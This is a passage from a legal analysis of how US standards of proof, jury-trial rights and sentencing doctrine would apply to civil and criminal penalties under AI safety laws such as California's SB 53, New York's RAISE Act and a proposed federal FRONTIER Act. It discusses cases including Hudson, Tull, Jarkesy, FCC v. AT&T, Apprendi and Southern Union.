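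The only factor that helped Ward was whether the conduct was already a crime, because an 1899 statute criminalized the same spill. The Court discounted this factor because Congress had passed the two provisions 70 years apart. Most violations of the AI laws would not be crimes. The main exception is lying, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A developer accused of that would have a slightly better argument than one accused of publishing late, but the argument would probably still fail.

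The government can easily meet the sixth factor, whether the penalty has a purpose other than punishment. Penalties encourage developers to disclose risks and report accidents, so that officials can respond before something worse happens. In *Hudson* it was enough that the fines helped keep the banking industry stable.

The two laws differ on the last factor, excessiveness. SB 53's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The federal maximum is $1 million a day, so it would reach $365 million for a document that is a year late. For a start-up that had earned $60 million over three years, the maximum would exceed those earnings after 61 days. The government could answer that a judge could set a far lower amount and that the catastrophes these laws aim to prevent could cost billions. Still, this is the company's best factor, and it might persuade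 a judge already uneasy about the size of the fine.

SB 53's penalty is therefore very likely civil. The federal penalty probably is too. Retribution and deterrence would help a developer argue otherwise only modestly, excessiveness would help somewhat more, and the Court has said that no single factor should control. A developer would have a better chance of having the penalty treated as criminal if the Supreme Court changed the test.

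In *Hudson*, Justice Breyer called the "clearest proof" language misleading because the Court had often just weighed the factors, and he would not rule out looking at the actual penalty. He cited a 1994 case in which the Court treated a Montana drug tax as the equivalent of a second prosecution. The tax was remarkably high, it applied only to people who had committed a crime, and the state collected it after arresting them. Justice Souter agreed with most of the majority's approach but warned that successful challenges might become more common as governments made more use of civil penalties. Both justices have since left the Court.

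The current Supreme Court restated the old test in a footnote to *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), which held that an order requiring a convicted bank robber to pay $7,567.25 in restitution was criminal punishment, mainly because federal law makes restitution part of the sentence. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would go much further. In his view, punishment originally meant any coercive penalty for a wrong against the public, whatever the legislature called it, and he gave as an example a federal pollution penalty of up to $37,500 a day. The proposed federal AI penalty would be about 27 times as high. A penalty sought by the Attorney General under SB 53 would also fit his definition.

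However, Thomas was writing about the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment. If a majority adopted his view, Congress or a state could not apply increased AI penalties to earlier violations. The government could still rely on *Regan* for the standard of proof, unless the Court extended his reasoning to criminal procedure in general.

### State courts

*Regan* and *E.M.D. Sales* interpret federal law. In a suit under a state statute, state law sets the standard of proof, which must meet the minimum that the Constitution requires.

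California's Evidence Code applies the preponderance standard "except as otherwise provided by law", so a developer who wants a higher standard has to find a law that provides one. One candidate is section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires plaintiffs seeking punitive damages to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The developer could argue that a civil penalty is also a punishment and should require the same standard of proof. But section 3294 covers damages in private lawsuits, and the legislature put nothing similar in SB 53's penalty section, even though it used the clear and convincing standard in the section on whistleblowers.

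California courts have also raised the standard of proof without a statute requiring it. In *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982), an appeals court required clear and convincing proof before a state board could revoke a doctor's license. Losing a license can end a person's career, but a $1 million fine would be a minor expense for most companies that SB 53 can penalize. A California court would therefore probably apply the default preponderance standard to the whole case, including whether the developer's training run passed 10^26 operations.

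New York seems to have the same rule. *Regan* listed it among the states that allowed penalties to be recovered on a preponderance, citing *People v. Briggs*, a nineteenth-century decision of the state's highest court. That rule would cover the Attorney General's lawsuits under the RAISE Act. *Steadman* is only an analogy for the $1,000-a-day fines that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose, because it interprets the federal procedure act. New York's own act has similar wording about substantial evidence. In *Miller v. DeBuono* (1997), the state's highest court held that due process required at least a preponderance before officials could list a nurse's aide on a registry of people who had abused patients. If the office applied the same minimum, it would have to find it more likely than not that a developer was covered and had failed to file.

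In *Regan*, the government's lawyers acknowledged a group of Illinois cases that took a middle position. The state didn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt in those cases, but it could not win a penalty on a "very slight" preponderance. The lawyers also conceded that a Vermont decision and a Kentucky one had gone against them. The Illinois cases are more than a century old, and a court applying SB 315 would probably start from the ordinary civil standard, but a developer with a close case on compute would still have good reason to cite them.

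### Should very large penalties require stronger proof?

The law professor Kenneth Mann gave the best-known argument for a middle course in "Punitive Civil Sanctions", a 1992 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Mann argued that legislatures had created many sanctions that punish people through civil procedure, and that these sanctions belonged to a middle ground between civil and criminal law that needed its own procedures. An intermediate standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, would fit such a system.

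Punitive damages, like civil penalties, take money from a defendant to punish and deter. Many states require clear and convincing evidence before a jury can award punitive damages, and Colorado requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison supports changing the statute to require a higher standard better than it supports a constitutional claim. In *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance v. Haslip* (1991), the Supreme Court saw much to be said for the higher standards but held that due process did not require them.

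Justice Powell, dissenting in *Steadman*, was mainly concerned with the severity and stigma of the sanction. He noted that courts had traditionally required clear and convincing evidence of fraud, and that Congress had passed the 1940 securities laws against that background. The SEC had ended the manager's career under a lower standard, although many criminal sentences, such as fines and probation, are far milder and still require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An AI developer could make the same complaint if it owed $100 million because a judge thought it 51 percent likely that its training run crossed the threshold, when even a $1,000 criminal fine requires the higher level of proof.

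Reputation may matter more to an AI developer than the fine. A finding that it misled the public about catastrophic risk could drive away customers and investors, and would be close to a finding of fraud. But federal law has moved away from Powell's view on this point. *E.M.D. Sales* lists securities fraud among the claims that need only a preponderance, so stigma alone doesn't raise the standard, at least in federal court.

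The defendants in these cases are also companies. *E.M.D. Sales* describes the rare exceptions as coercive action "against an individual", and the people who have benefited from them stood to lose their freedom, their children or their citizenship, none of which a company can lose. A company's owners and employees can still be badly hurt, especially at a start-up that a few months of daily penalties would bankrupt. Limiting the amount may protect them better than raising the standard of proof. *Hudson* noted that the Eighth Amendment already prohibits excessive civil fines, and a court can reduce a fine under it without making every violation harder to prove.

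A higher standard would also let more real violations go unpunished. Under the cost formula, the clear and convincing standard makes sense only if a wrongful penalty is at least three times as bad as a missed violation. A wrongful fine moves money from the company to the government, so society loses less than the company does, unless the fine destroys the company or scares other developers away from useful work. A missed violation could mean that officials don't learn about a dangerous model until it has hurt someone. On those assumptions, it is difficult to show that a wrongful penalty is three times as bad. It is easier when the violation is trivial and the fine is enormous, for example when a safe developer posts a document a year late under a law that allows fines of $1 million a day.

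This last case is a reason for legislators to change the penalty or the standard, and courts have mostly left that choice to them. Kavanaugh declined to "choose sides in a policy debate" when the employees in *E.M.D. Sales* asked for a higher standard on policy grounds. Congress could cap the total fine for a single missing document. Or, as with punitive damages, it could require a preponderance for the violation and for fines up to, say, $10 million, and clear and convincing evidence of deliberate concealment for larger fines. The developer in the close compute case would still have to publish its safety plan and might pay a fine, but the government couldn't ruin it with a fine based on a 55 percent estimate.

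## Who finds the threshold facts: an agency, a judge or a jury?

Two people can apply the preponderance standard to the same chip records and disagree about whether a developer passed 10^26 operations. When the evidence is close, the result may depend on who decides, which in American law could be a jury, a judge or the agency that brought the case.

A federal civil jury has at least six members and normally must be unanimous, so the government has to convince every juror that the developer more likely than not crossed the threshold. In a trial without a jury, it has to convince one judge. In an agency hearing, the people deciding the case often work for the agency that brought it. On appeal, courts give some deference to the findings of juries, judges and agencies. But when an agency finds a fact and a court asks only whether the evidence was adequate, nobody outside the agency decides whether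 the fact is more likely true than not.

The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than $20. When the states ratified it in 1791, English courts of law used juries and mostly awarded money. In courts of equity, a judge sat without a jury and issued orders such as injunctions. Federal courts therefore decide whether a modern lawsuit requires a jury by asking which kind of 18th-century case it most resembles.

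### Liability for the jury, the amount for the judge

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test in *Tull v. United States* (1987), a case against a real estate developer who had dumped fill on the island of Chincoteague, Virginia. The Clean Water Act allowed penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and the government asked for the maximum of $22.89 million. Tull admitted that he had placed the fill without a permit but argued that the law did not apply because the properties were not "wetlands". The trial judge refused his request for a jury and ruled against him after a 15-day trial. The judge imposed $325,000 in penalties but would suspend $250,000 of that if Tull restored a waterway.

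The Supreme Court held that Tull had a right to a jury on liability. English courts had treated a suit for a civil penalty as a type of debt suit, which juries heard. The Court gave even more weight to the penalty's purpose, which was to punish, because only courts of law could impose penalties for that purpose. The government also wanted an injunction covering a small part of the land, but the Court held that adding such a claim doesn't take away the right to a jury on issues the two claims share.

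Tull had no right to a jury on the amount of the penalty. Justice Brennan reasoned that Congress could have fixed the penalty itself and so could leave it to judges, who are used to weighing factors such as the seriousness of the violation, earlier violations and good faith. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed on this point. He could recall no earlier civil case in which a jury decided liability and a judge set the sum, and he thought the idea appealed only because criminal sentencing works that way. If criminal trials were the model, he wrote, the government should have to prove liability beyond reasonable doubt. Having chosen a civil suit with its lower standard, it "must take the bitter with the sweet" and let jurors set the amount.

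The Court rejected Scalia's argument. A company facing a federal civil penalty is therefore tried on liability under the civil standard of proof, and a judge then sets the amount, much as at a criminal sentencing.

### Penalties an agency imposes itself

Tull's case was a lawsuit, but Congress has also let agencies impose penalties without going to court. From 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could either sue for penalties in fraud cases or impose them itself. It accused George Jarkesy, whose two investment funds had raised about $24 million, of misleading investors, and chose to hear the case itself. In 2020 it fined Jarkesy and his firm $300,000. Jarkesy could appeal to a federal court, but the law required the court to treat the SEC's factual findings as "conclusive" if the record sufficiently supported them.

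In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitles a defendant to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the remedy was "all but dispositive" because the penalties were meant to punish and deter. The Court found further support in the similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud.

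The standard of proof was a preponderance of the evidence both in-house and in court, so the ruling changed only who applied it. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, cited a report that the SEC had won about 90 percent of its contested in-house cases and 69 percent of its cases in court. The SEC's choice of which cases to keep in-house may explain part of that gap, but the procedures also differed. In-house judges could admit hearsay that a court would exclude, and sworn statements taken without the defendant present often replaced live testimony. In a compute dispute, an agency with similar rules might rely on a former engineer's statement that the chips ran around the clock, and the developer's lawyers might never get to question the engineer.

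*Jarkesy* left room for some in-house penalties. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had let a workplace safety agency fine employers without a jury because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. Roberts compared those rules to a detailed building code. A trench wall could be vertical in solid rock, for example, but had to slope at 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. A duty to register after training a model with more than 10^26 operations is much closer to the trench rule than to fraud, while a ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk is closer to fraud. An AI agency could therefore argue that it needs a jury only for the second kind of case. Relying on this argument would be risky for Congress, because Roberts treated the remedy as more important than the type of claim and declined to say whether later cases had already overruled *Atlas Roofing*.

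### Penalty orders that don't bind

Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. News reports in 2018 revealed security breaches. In one, a Missouri sheriff reportedly got location data by uploading irrelevant documents where the system called for something like a warrant. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, concluded that the carriers had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data. In 2024 it issued penalty orders of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) reports two more orders from the same investigation, of roughly $80 million against T-Mobile and $12 million against Sprint.

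The FCC had used an informal process in which it sends a notice of the alleged violation, considers the company's written reply and issues an order. The company can pay and appeal, in which case judges review the agency's record without a jury and largely defer to its view of the facts. Or it can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues within five years. AT&T and Verizon paid and appealed, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and another ruled against Verizon.

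The FCC won *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* in the U.S. Supreme Court on June 4, 2026, by eight votes to one. Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment doesn't fix when a jury must become involved, as long as a company can insist on one before a final decision on what it owes. The FCC's orders created no obligation to pay. The agency can't seize a company's assets, charge interest or penalties for nonpayment, or use an unpaid order against the company in its other proceedings. If the Justice Department sues, the facts and law are decided afresh, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all." The SEC, by contrast, could have enforced Jarkesy's penalty immediately by garnishing his wages. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes in *Supreme Court opinion on FCC penalties elevates the importance of DOJ's enforcement* that the Justice Department will have the burden of proof at the new trial.

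Justice Thomas agreed that the law should work this way in future, but he dissented because it hadn't when the carriers received their orders. The orders told them to pay within 30 days, and the FCC had insisted at the time that it didn't need a court or a jury. Several lower courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. Thomas thought the carriers had paid more than $100 million in good faith and should get a chance to respond under the correct rules. The majority left open whether they could recover the money by arguing that the orders had misled them.

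### An AI regulator on the FCC's model

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't need this arrangement for its ordinary penalties, because the government would have to collect them in court, where *Tull* would entitle the developer to a jury on liability. The bill's emergency orders are a separate problem. Suppose Congress later gave an AI agency the FCC's powers, and the agency ordered a developer to pay $20 million because it thought there was a 55 percent chance that a training run had passed 10^26 operations.

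If the developer paid and appealed, the judges would ask whether the agency's estimate was reasonable, and would probably uphold it. If the developer refused to pay, a jury would hear the evidence from the beginning and give the agency's 55 percent no weight. A developer that disputes the number of operations should therefore prefer to refuse. One that accepts the number but argues that fine-tuning shouldn't count has less to lose by appealing, because appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves.

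Waiting for a lawsuit has drawbacks, though. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises phone companies, argues in *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* that the FCC keeps considerable practical leverage because a suit may take years to arrive and is expensive to defend. The firm advises companies to preserve more evidence than the agency asks for, since a jury may care about different things. An AI developer would need to keep its chip logs for at least five years, along with records of which chips sat idle, and the engineers who could explain them might have left by then.

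The Justice Department could also decline to sue after looking at the evidence and considering its other priorities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. It would likely drop a case that the agency itself rates at 55 percent. That protects developers from weak cases, but an agency could be right about a violation and never collect anything.

Congress could give the agency's estimate more weight than the FCC's findings get. The Supreme Court relied on two cases, from 1915 and 1920, in which official reports counted as prima facie evidence at a later jury trial, meaning they were enough to establish a fact unless the other side answered them. Neither arrangement violated the Seventh Amendment, because the jury still made the final decision. A statute could treat an AI agency's compute estimate the same way, so that the developer would have to produce its logs or risk losing.

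Another option is to let the company choose between an agency hearing and a jury trial from the start. Members of Congress introduced bills to do this after *Jarkesy*, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC decision gives the idea some support. A developer that wanted to keep the details of a training run out of a public trial might well choose the agency hearing.

### State courts

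The Seventh Amendment's civil jury right doesn't apply in state courts, so *Jarkesy* wouldn't stop New York's new AI office from fining a developer $1,000 a day after its own hearing. Any right to a jury would have to come from New York law.

California's constitution preserves the right to a jury for the kinds of claims that juries heard in 1850, when the state adopted it, according to the At the Lectern blog post *No jury trial right in government's consumer protection action for civil penalties* (2020). In the state's leading case, *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020), the government sought civil penalties and an injunction under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. An appeals court, relying mainly on *Tull*, held that the defendants could have a jury. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that these claims were essentially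 equitable, in part because the unfair competition law gives a judge wide discretion to decide whether a violation has occurred. It limited its holding to those two laws and expressed no opinion on other statutes that combine injunctions with civil penalties.

It is therefore an open question whether a developer sued under SB 53 could have a jury. The developer's best argument is that SB 53 resembles the Clean Water Act more than the unfair competition law, because SB 53's penalty section provides only for money and a judge has no discretion over whether a training run passed 10^26 operations. The jury right also extends to claims "of a like nature" to those of 1850, as the Daily Journal's *The verdict is in on PAGA jury trials* explains, and a suit to collect a statutory penalty is an old kind of claim.

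The state could answer with Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn people about toxic chemicals. Like SB 53, it has fairly specific duties and civil penalties, and the law firm Pillsbury describes trials without juries as the status quo in Proposition 65 cases. But Proposition 65 also authorizes injunctions, which makes it easier to call such a suit equitable. The developer's argument seems slightly stronger based on the text, though no court has ruled on it. Getting a jury might not help the developer much in a close case, since a civil jury in California can reach a verdict with nine votes out of 12.

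### Which AI facts would go to the jury

Tull's only real defense was that his land was not wetlands, so the Clean Water Act did not apply. The number of operations would similarly determine whether the FRONTIER Act applied to a developer. Under *Tull*, a jury should therefore decide disputes about that number in a federal penalty suit, as well as disputes about revenue or AI spending. The judge would still tell the jury which operations count, and could decide the dispute without the jury if the evidence allowed only one answer, for instance if every credible estimate fell between 3 and 5 × 10^26.

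Juries have decided technical coverage questions like these. The Environmental Law Institute's *Jury Finds Defendant in Violation of Clean Water Act 404* describes what was apparently the first such trial after *Tull*, in which a jury in western Pennsylvania found that a landowner had filled wetlands without a permit and left the remedy to the judge.

The judge would decide how severe the violation was. California courts would probably leave that to the judge too, even if they allowed a jury on liability. In a 2017 opinion excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the state's Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that judges traditionally calculate penalties that depend on several factors. *Tull* doesn't specify a standard of proof for the facts used to set the penalty. If the government said that five million people had used a model and the developer said one million, the judge could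 decide on a figure without asking the jury.

The size of a training run can matter to both liability and the penalty. A jury would normally say only whether the run passed 10^26 operations, but a judge might want to know whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 before deciding how serious the violation was. A judge who thought the true figure was 0.95 × 10^26 would presumably have to accept the jury's verdict on liability. *Tull* would not stop that judge from imposing a small penalty because the case was close, which would soften the effect of a liability finding based on a bare preponderance of the evidence.

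The number of days is harder to classify. The government's demand in *Tull* was equal to 2,289 daily penalties, but the Court never said who should count the days. A court could treat the count as part of calculating the amount, which is the judge's job. The FRONTIER Act, however, would treat each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer could argue that each day raises its own question of liability. If the dispute is over whether a company became a large developer on March 1 or May 1, whether it was one on April 1 is the same kind of question as whether Tull's land was wetlands. The developer's argument seems stronger, especially with up to $61 million depending on the answer. A judge could avoid the problem by asking the jury to write on its verdict form the date the company became a large developer.

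The number of violations is sometimes a legal question rather than a factual one. If the parties agree that a developer left three required items out of one report, the judge would interpret the statute to decide whether that is one violation or three.

Neither *Jarkesy* nor *Tull* decides who must find a fact that raises the maximum penalty, such as an earlier violation. In a criminal case, it would generally be the jury. *Jarkesy* described the facts separating the SEC's three penalty tiers, such as fraud or large losses, as "legal in nature". A developer could cite that phrase to argue that a jury must find any fact that opens a higher tier. But Roberts was explaining why the penalties were punitive, and he didn't say whether a judge or a jury should find those facts. *Tull* included earlier violations among the factors a judge may weigh, but only in setting a penalty within a fixed limit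 of $10,000 a day.

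## What does criminal law require for facts that raise a sentence?

In an American criminal case, prosecutors must prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum sentence or the mandatory minimum. The judge can decide most other facts that affect the sentence, such as how much money a fraud cost its victims, on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court set this rule in 2000. Before then, a legislature could often keep a fact from the jury by leaving it out of the definition of the crime.

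### Sentencing factors and *Apprendi*

In 1982 Pennsylvania set a minimum of five years in prison for anyone who visibly possessed a gun while committing certain serious crimes. After the conviction, the judge rather than the jury decided whether the defendant had done so, on a preponderance of the evidence. Trial judges in four cases refused to apply the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by one vote in *McMillan v. Pennsylvania* (1986). Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion called visible possession a "sentencing factor", a fact that a judge weighs when choosing a punishment, rather than an element of the crime. He reasoned that judges had always taken weapons into account, and that Pennsylvania had only told them how much weight to give one, without changing the maximum sentences.

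Rehnquist also saw no sign that Pennsylvania had designed the gun finding to be "a tail which wags the dog of the substantive offense". This implied that a finding might require stronger proof, or a jury, if it mattered much more to the sentence than the conviction itself, but the Court didn't say how much more.

Fourteen years later it adopted a clearer rule in a case about racial bias. Charles Apprendi fired shots into a Black family's home in New Jersey and pleaded guilty to firearms offenses, the most serious of which carried up to 10 years. The state's hate crime law allowed up to 20 years if the offender had acted out of bias. The judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that Apprendi had, and sentenced him to 12 years.

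The U.S. Supreme Court's *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) overturned, by five votes to four, a 12-year sentence that was two years above the statutory maximum. Prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, "any fact that increases the penalty for a crime beyond the prescribed statutory maximum", except a prior conviction. Justice Stevens wrote that the test is whether the finding exposes the defendant to more punishment than the jury's verdict allows, whatever label the legislature uses. The rule applies however small the increase. It did not require such proof for a finding that raised a sentence from one year to ten, as long as ten was the maximum.

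The exception for earlier convictions comes from a 1998 decision. One justification is that an earlier conviction already followed a jury trial or a guilty plea, in a case where the defendant had the right to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Four extensions of the rule

In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), a man who had kidnapped his estranged wife pleaded guilty to a crime with a 10-year maximum. State sentencing rules set a standard range of 49 to 53 months, which the judge could exceed only after finding certain extra facts. The judge found "deliberate cruelty" and imposed 90 months. That was well under 10 years, but the Supreme Court ruled for the defendant. LexBlog's *Supreme Court Holds That Restitution Is a Criminal Penalty* (2026) describes the relevant maximum as the highest sentence that the jury's verdict or the defendant's admissions support without further findings. The constitutional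 maximum can therefore be lower than the one printed in the statute.

This called the federal sentencing guidelines into question, since judges had to follow them. A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which under the guidelines supported a sentence of just under 22 years at most. The judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that he had sold another 566 grams and obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 30 years. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Court held that this violated the right to a jury. But a different majority chose the remedy, which was to make the guidelines advisory rather than send the extra facts to juries. Judges could still find the same facts by the same standard, because the findings no longer required a higher sentence.

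In *Alleyne v. United States* (2013), the Court held that a jury must also find any fact that raises a mandatory minimum sentence, which ended the practice *McMillan* had approved. Federal law required at least five years for carrying a gun during a violent crime and at least seven for brandishing it. The jury found only that Allen Alleyne or his accomplice had used or carried a gun, and the judge found the brandishing.

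In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), the Court narrowed the exception for prior convictions. Paul Erlinger had admitted possessing a gun as a felon, a crime with a 10-year maximum at the time. The sentence became 15 years to life if he had three earlier convictions for violent or serious drug crimes committed on different occasions. Erlinger said his old burglary convictions came from a single episode, but the judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that the burglaries took place on different occasions. The Court held, six to three, that a jury had to decide that question. Under the exception, a judge can find only that a conviction exists and what crime it was for. *Rimlawi v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court order that includes an opinion by Justice Gorsuch, quotes *Erlinger* as holding that "only a jury" may find facts that increase the prescribed range of penalties.

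### A fine for each day

Most of these defendants faced prison. The closest precedent for a large company is a case about a mercury spill. A subsidiary of Southern Union, a natural gas distributor, stored liquid mercury without a permit at a building in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. In 2004 some young people broke in, played with the mercury and spread it around the building and their apartment complex. Residents had to leave during the cleanup, and most took tests for mercury poisoning.

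A jury convicted Southern Union of knowingly storing hazardous waste without a permit. The law allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. The verdict form gave the dates as "on or about September 19, 2002 to October 19, 2004", which is 762 days, so the probation office calculated a maximum of $38.1 million. But the judge had instructed the jury that it could convict if it found a violation on even one day. Southern Union argued that the verdict supported a fine of only $50,000. The judge thought the jury had meant all 762 days, and imposed a $6 million fine and a $12 million community service obligation. At $50,000 a day, the fine alone would have required a finding of at least 120 days.

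In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that *Apprendi* applies to fines. It reversed an appeals court that had disagreed with the trial court about what the jury found but upheld the sentence because it thought *Apprendi* didn't cover fines. Justice Sotomayor saw "no principled basis" for treating fines differently from prison, and thought it irrelevant that fines are less severe, as the government had argued. If a fine is large enough to give the defendant a right to a jury, the jury must find the facts that set its maximum. Very small fines don't trigger that right. The Court had earlier held that a union fined $10,000 had no right to a jury, but that another union fined $52 million did.

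The government also argued that counting days only measures the harm a crime did and doesn't define a new crime. Sotomayor rejected that distinction and added that it didn't describe this case anyway, because the judge had to conclude that the company committed the offense on each of the 762 days. That reasoning would help a developer argue that a jury should count the days of an AI violation, but only by analogy, because AI penalties are civil.

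### The argument over history

The two sides in *Southern Union* agreed that English and early American judges usually had wide discretion over fines. They disagreed about cases where a statute tied the maximum fine to a fact, such as the value of stolen goods. Sotomayor relied on nineteenth-century cases in which the prosecution had to state the value in the indictment and prove it to the jury. In Illinois, for example, the fine for arson equaled the value of the property burned, and an 1833 decision required the indictment to state that value. An 1872 treatise on criminal procedure gave the same rule for crimes in general.

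Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Kennedy and Alito, thought this evidence weak. About 10 states, including Illinois, had passed laws that let juries choose the punishment, so their juries also found the facts that went into it. He argued that larceny cases proved little, because the value of the goods had long separated grand from petty larceny and so was part of the crime. Breyer conceded that one federal case, from Kansas in 1895, supported the majority, but he thought a single case was not enough.

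His best evidence was *United States v. Tyler* (1812). Congress had set the fine for illegal exports at four times the value of the goods. The indictment described 19 barrels of pearl ash worth $600, but the jury convicted the defendant over pot ash worth $280. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the jury didn't need to value the goods. Sotomayor answered that the justices in *Tyler* were interpreting one statute, gave very little explanation and never mentioned the right to a jury.

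The historical evidence seems weak on both sides. Breyer showed that judges traditionally controlled the size of fines, but in most of his examples no legal maximum depended on a disputed fact, so judges had no limit to exceed. Sotomayor asked the more relevant question, but most of her evidence dates from decades after 1791, when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment and its right to a criminal jury. Her argument from consistency was stronger. Once the Court had decided that a judge couldn't add two years to Apprendi's sentence, it was hard to explain why a judge could multiply a fine by 120.

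Breyer's practical objections have held up better. A company can't easily tell a jury that it committed no violation but that, if it did, the violation lasted 20 days instead of 30. Prosecutors may also be able to present evidence that the judge would otherwise have excluded. Southern Union had tried to keep the jury from hearing about the evacuation of the apartments, but that evidence might be admissible to show how long the mercury was there. Breyer also noted that 97 percent of federal convictions came from guilty pleas, so he expected the main effect to be on bargaining. If the facts behind a fine are too hard to prove, prosecutors can threaten a person with a longer prison term, but not a company. Business groups told the Court that exempting fines from the jury requirement would put more pressure on innocent defendants to plead guilty.

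### Twice the gain or loss

The Alternative Fines Act, a general provision of federal criminal law, allows a fine of up to twice what anyone gained from a crime or twice what victims lost, whichever is greater. It matters most for companies, because without it their maximum fine for a felony is usually $500,000 per count, unless the statute that defines the crime sets a higher one.

Under *Southern Union*, a jury should have to find the gain or loss whenever prosecutors use it to raise the maximum fine. Suppose a company commits a felony with the ordinary $500,000 limit, and the government says it made $20 million from the crime. If the jury convicts without deciding the amount, the judge can impose at most $500,000. If the jury finds beyond reasonable doubt that the gain was at least $12 million, but no more than that, the limit is $24 million, twice that gain. If it finds the whole $20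 million, the limit is $40 million. The judge can't exceed the limit set by the jury's finding, even if the judge considers the full gain highly probable. No jury finding is needed if the company admits the amount in a plea agreement.

The Act doesn't let a judge base a fine on gain or loss if calculating the amount would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process". Breyer thought that juries would make such complications more common, because corporate trials often involve price-fixing, long-running pollution or complex fraud. He thought legislatures might respond by giving judges very wide discretion or by fixing the fines in advance. He compared fixed fines to a tenth-century English system in which the penalty for perjury was three cows, regardless of how serious the lie was or how rich the liar was.

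### What judges still find on a preponderance

After a conviction, a judge can still find facts on a preponderance of the evidence if they affect only the choice of sentence within the legal range. In *United States v. Cheema* (2025), the Second Circuit restated that a judge may consider conduct that prosecutors never charged, as long as it raises neither the statutory minimum nor the maximum. *Erlinger* hasn't changed this for the federal guidelines. According to Casemine's *United States v. Cornelius* (2025), a commentary on a Seventh Circuit order, that court refused to require a jury to find that a defendant had possessed a gun in connection with another felony, because the guidelines are only advisory.

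The effect on a sentence can still be very large. A jury can convict someone of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, without deciding how much the victims lost. The judge then makes a reasonable estimate of the loss and looks it up in a table in the sentencing guidelines. Under the table in force until the end of October 2026, a loss of $3 million gave a first offender a recommended range of 46 to 57 months, before other adjustments, and a loss of $10 million raised it to 70 to 87 months. A judge who thought it 55 percent likely that the higher figure was right could add about two years to the recommended sentence.

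The old loss table had 16 tiers, according to the law firm Benesch (2026). The U.S. Sentencing Commission simplified it and raised its amounts for inflation, and the new version applies to people sentenced on or after November 1, 2026. According to the Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), the change also covers the table judges use to calculate the starting point for corporate fines. Neither table lets a judge impose a fine above the maximum that the jury's findings support.

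Some judges tried to require stronger proof as the effect on the sentence grew. From the early 1990s, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required clear and convincing evidence when a finding had an "extremely disproportionate" effect on the recommended sentence. The rule drew partly on Rehnquist's warning against letting a sentencing finding become the tail that wags the dog, and it resembles proposals to require stronger proof for very large civil penalties. In *United States v. Lucas* (2024), a larger panel of the court abandoned the exception and held that due process requires only a preponderance of the evidence. The exception had lasted more than 30 years and was the only federal test of a sliding standard at sentencing on that scale.

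### Conduct that a jury rejected

A judge can sometimes increase a sentence based on conduct of which a jury acquitted the defendant. Police found cocaine in Vernon Watts's kitchen and two loaded guns in his bedroom closet. A jury convicted him of the drug offense and acquitted him of using a gun in connection with it. The judge found on a preponderance of the evidence that the guns were connected to the drugs, and increased the sentence. In *United States v. Watts* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed this, on the same reasoning that had let the government seek a civil tax penalty from Mitchell after his acquittal.

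The logic is sound within its limits, but it makes the jury's verdict matter less than a defendant would expect. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *United States v. Cardenas-Ramirez* that it was "deeply troubled" by the practice. Law360 reports that Justice Kavanaugh, as an appeals judge, called it "a dubious infringement" of due process and jury trial rights. Justice Thomas joined a 2014 dissent that urged the Supreme Court to take up the issue.

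The Sentencing Commission acted before the Court did. Since November 2024, its guidelines have barred judges from counting conduct in the guideline calculation if a federal jury acquitted the defendant of it, unless the same conduct also helps to establish the crime of conviction. But as Casemine explains in a commentary on a Third Circuit case, judges can still consider acquitted conduct when weighing the general factors that govern every federal sentence, and these allow a sentence above the recommended range.

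Defendants have continued to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider. Rami Ghanem received 30 years for offenses connected to arms trafficking, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the sentence in 2025. According to Devin's Digest's *Interesting sentencing decision* (2025), the court relied on *Watts* to reject a complaint that the judge had used conduct from a dismissed charge. In *Reply in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Ghanem's lawyers, Coleman, Katyal and colleagues (2026), say the judge's findings added 22 years to his sentence. They also argue that *Watts* deserves limited weight because the Court decided it without full briefing or oral argument.

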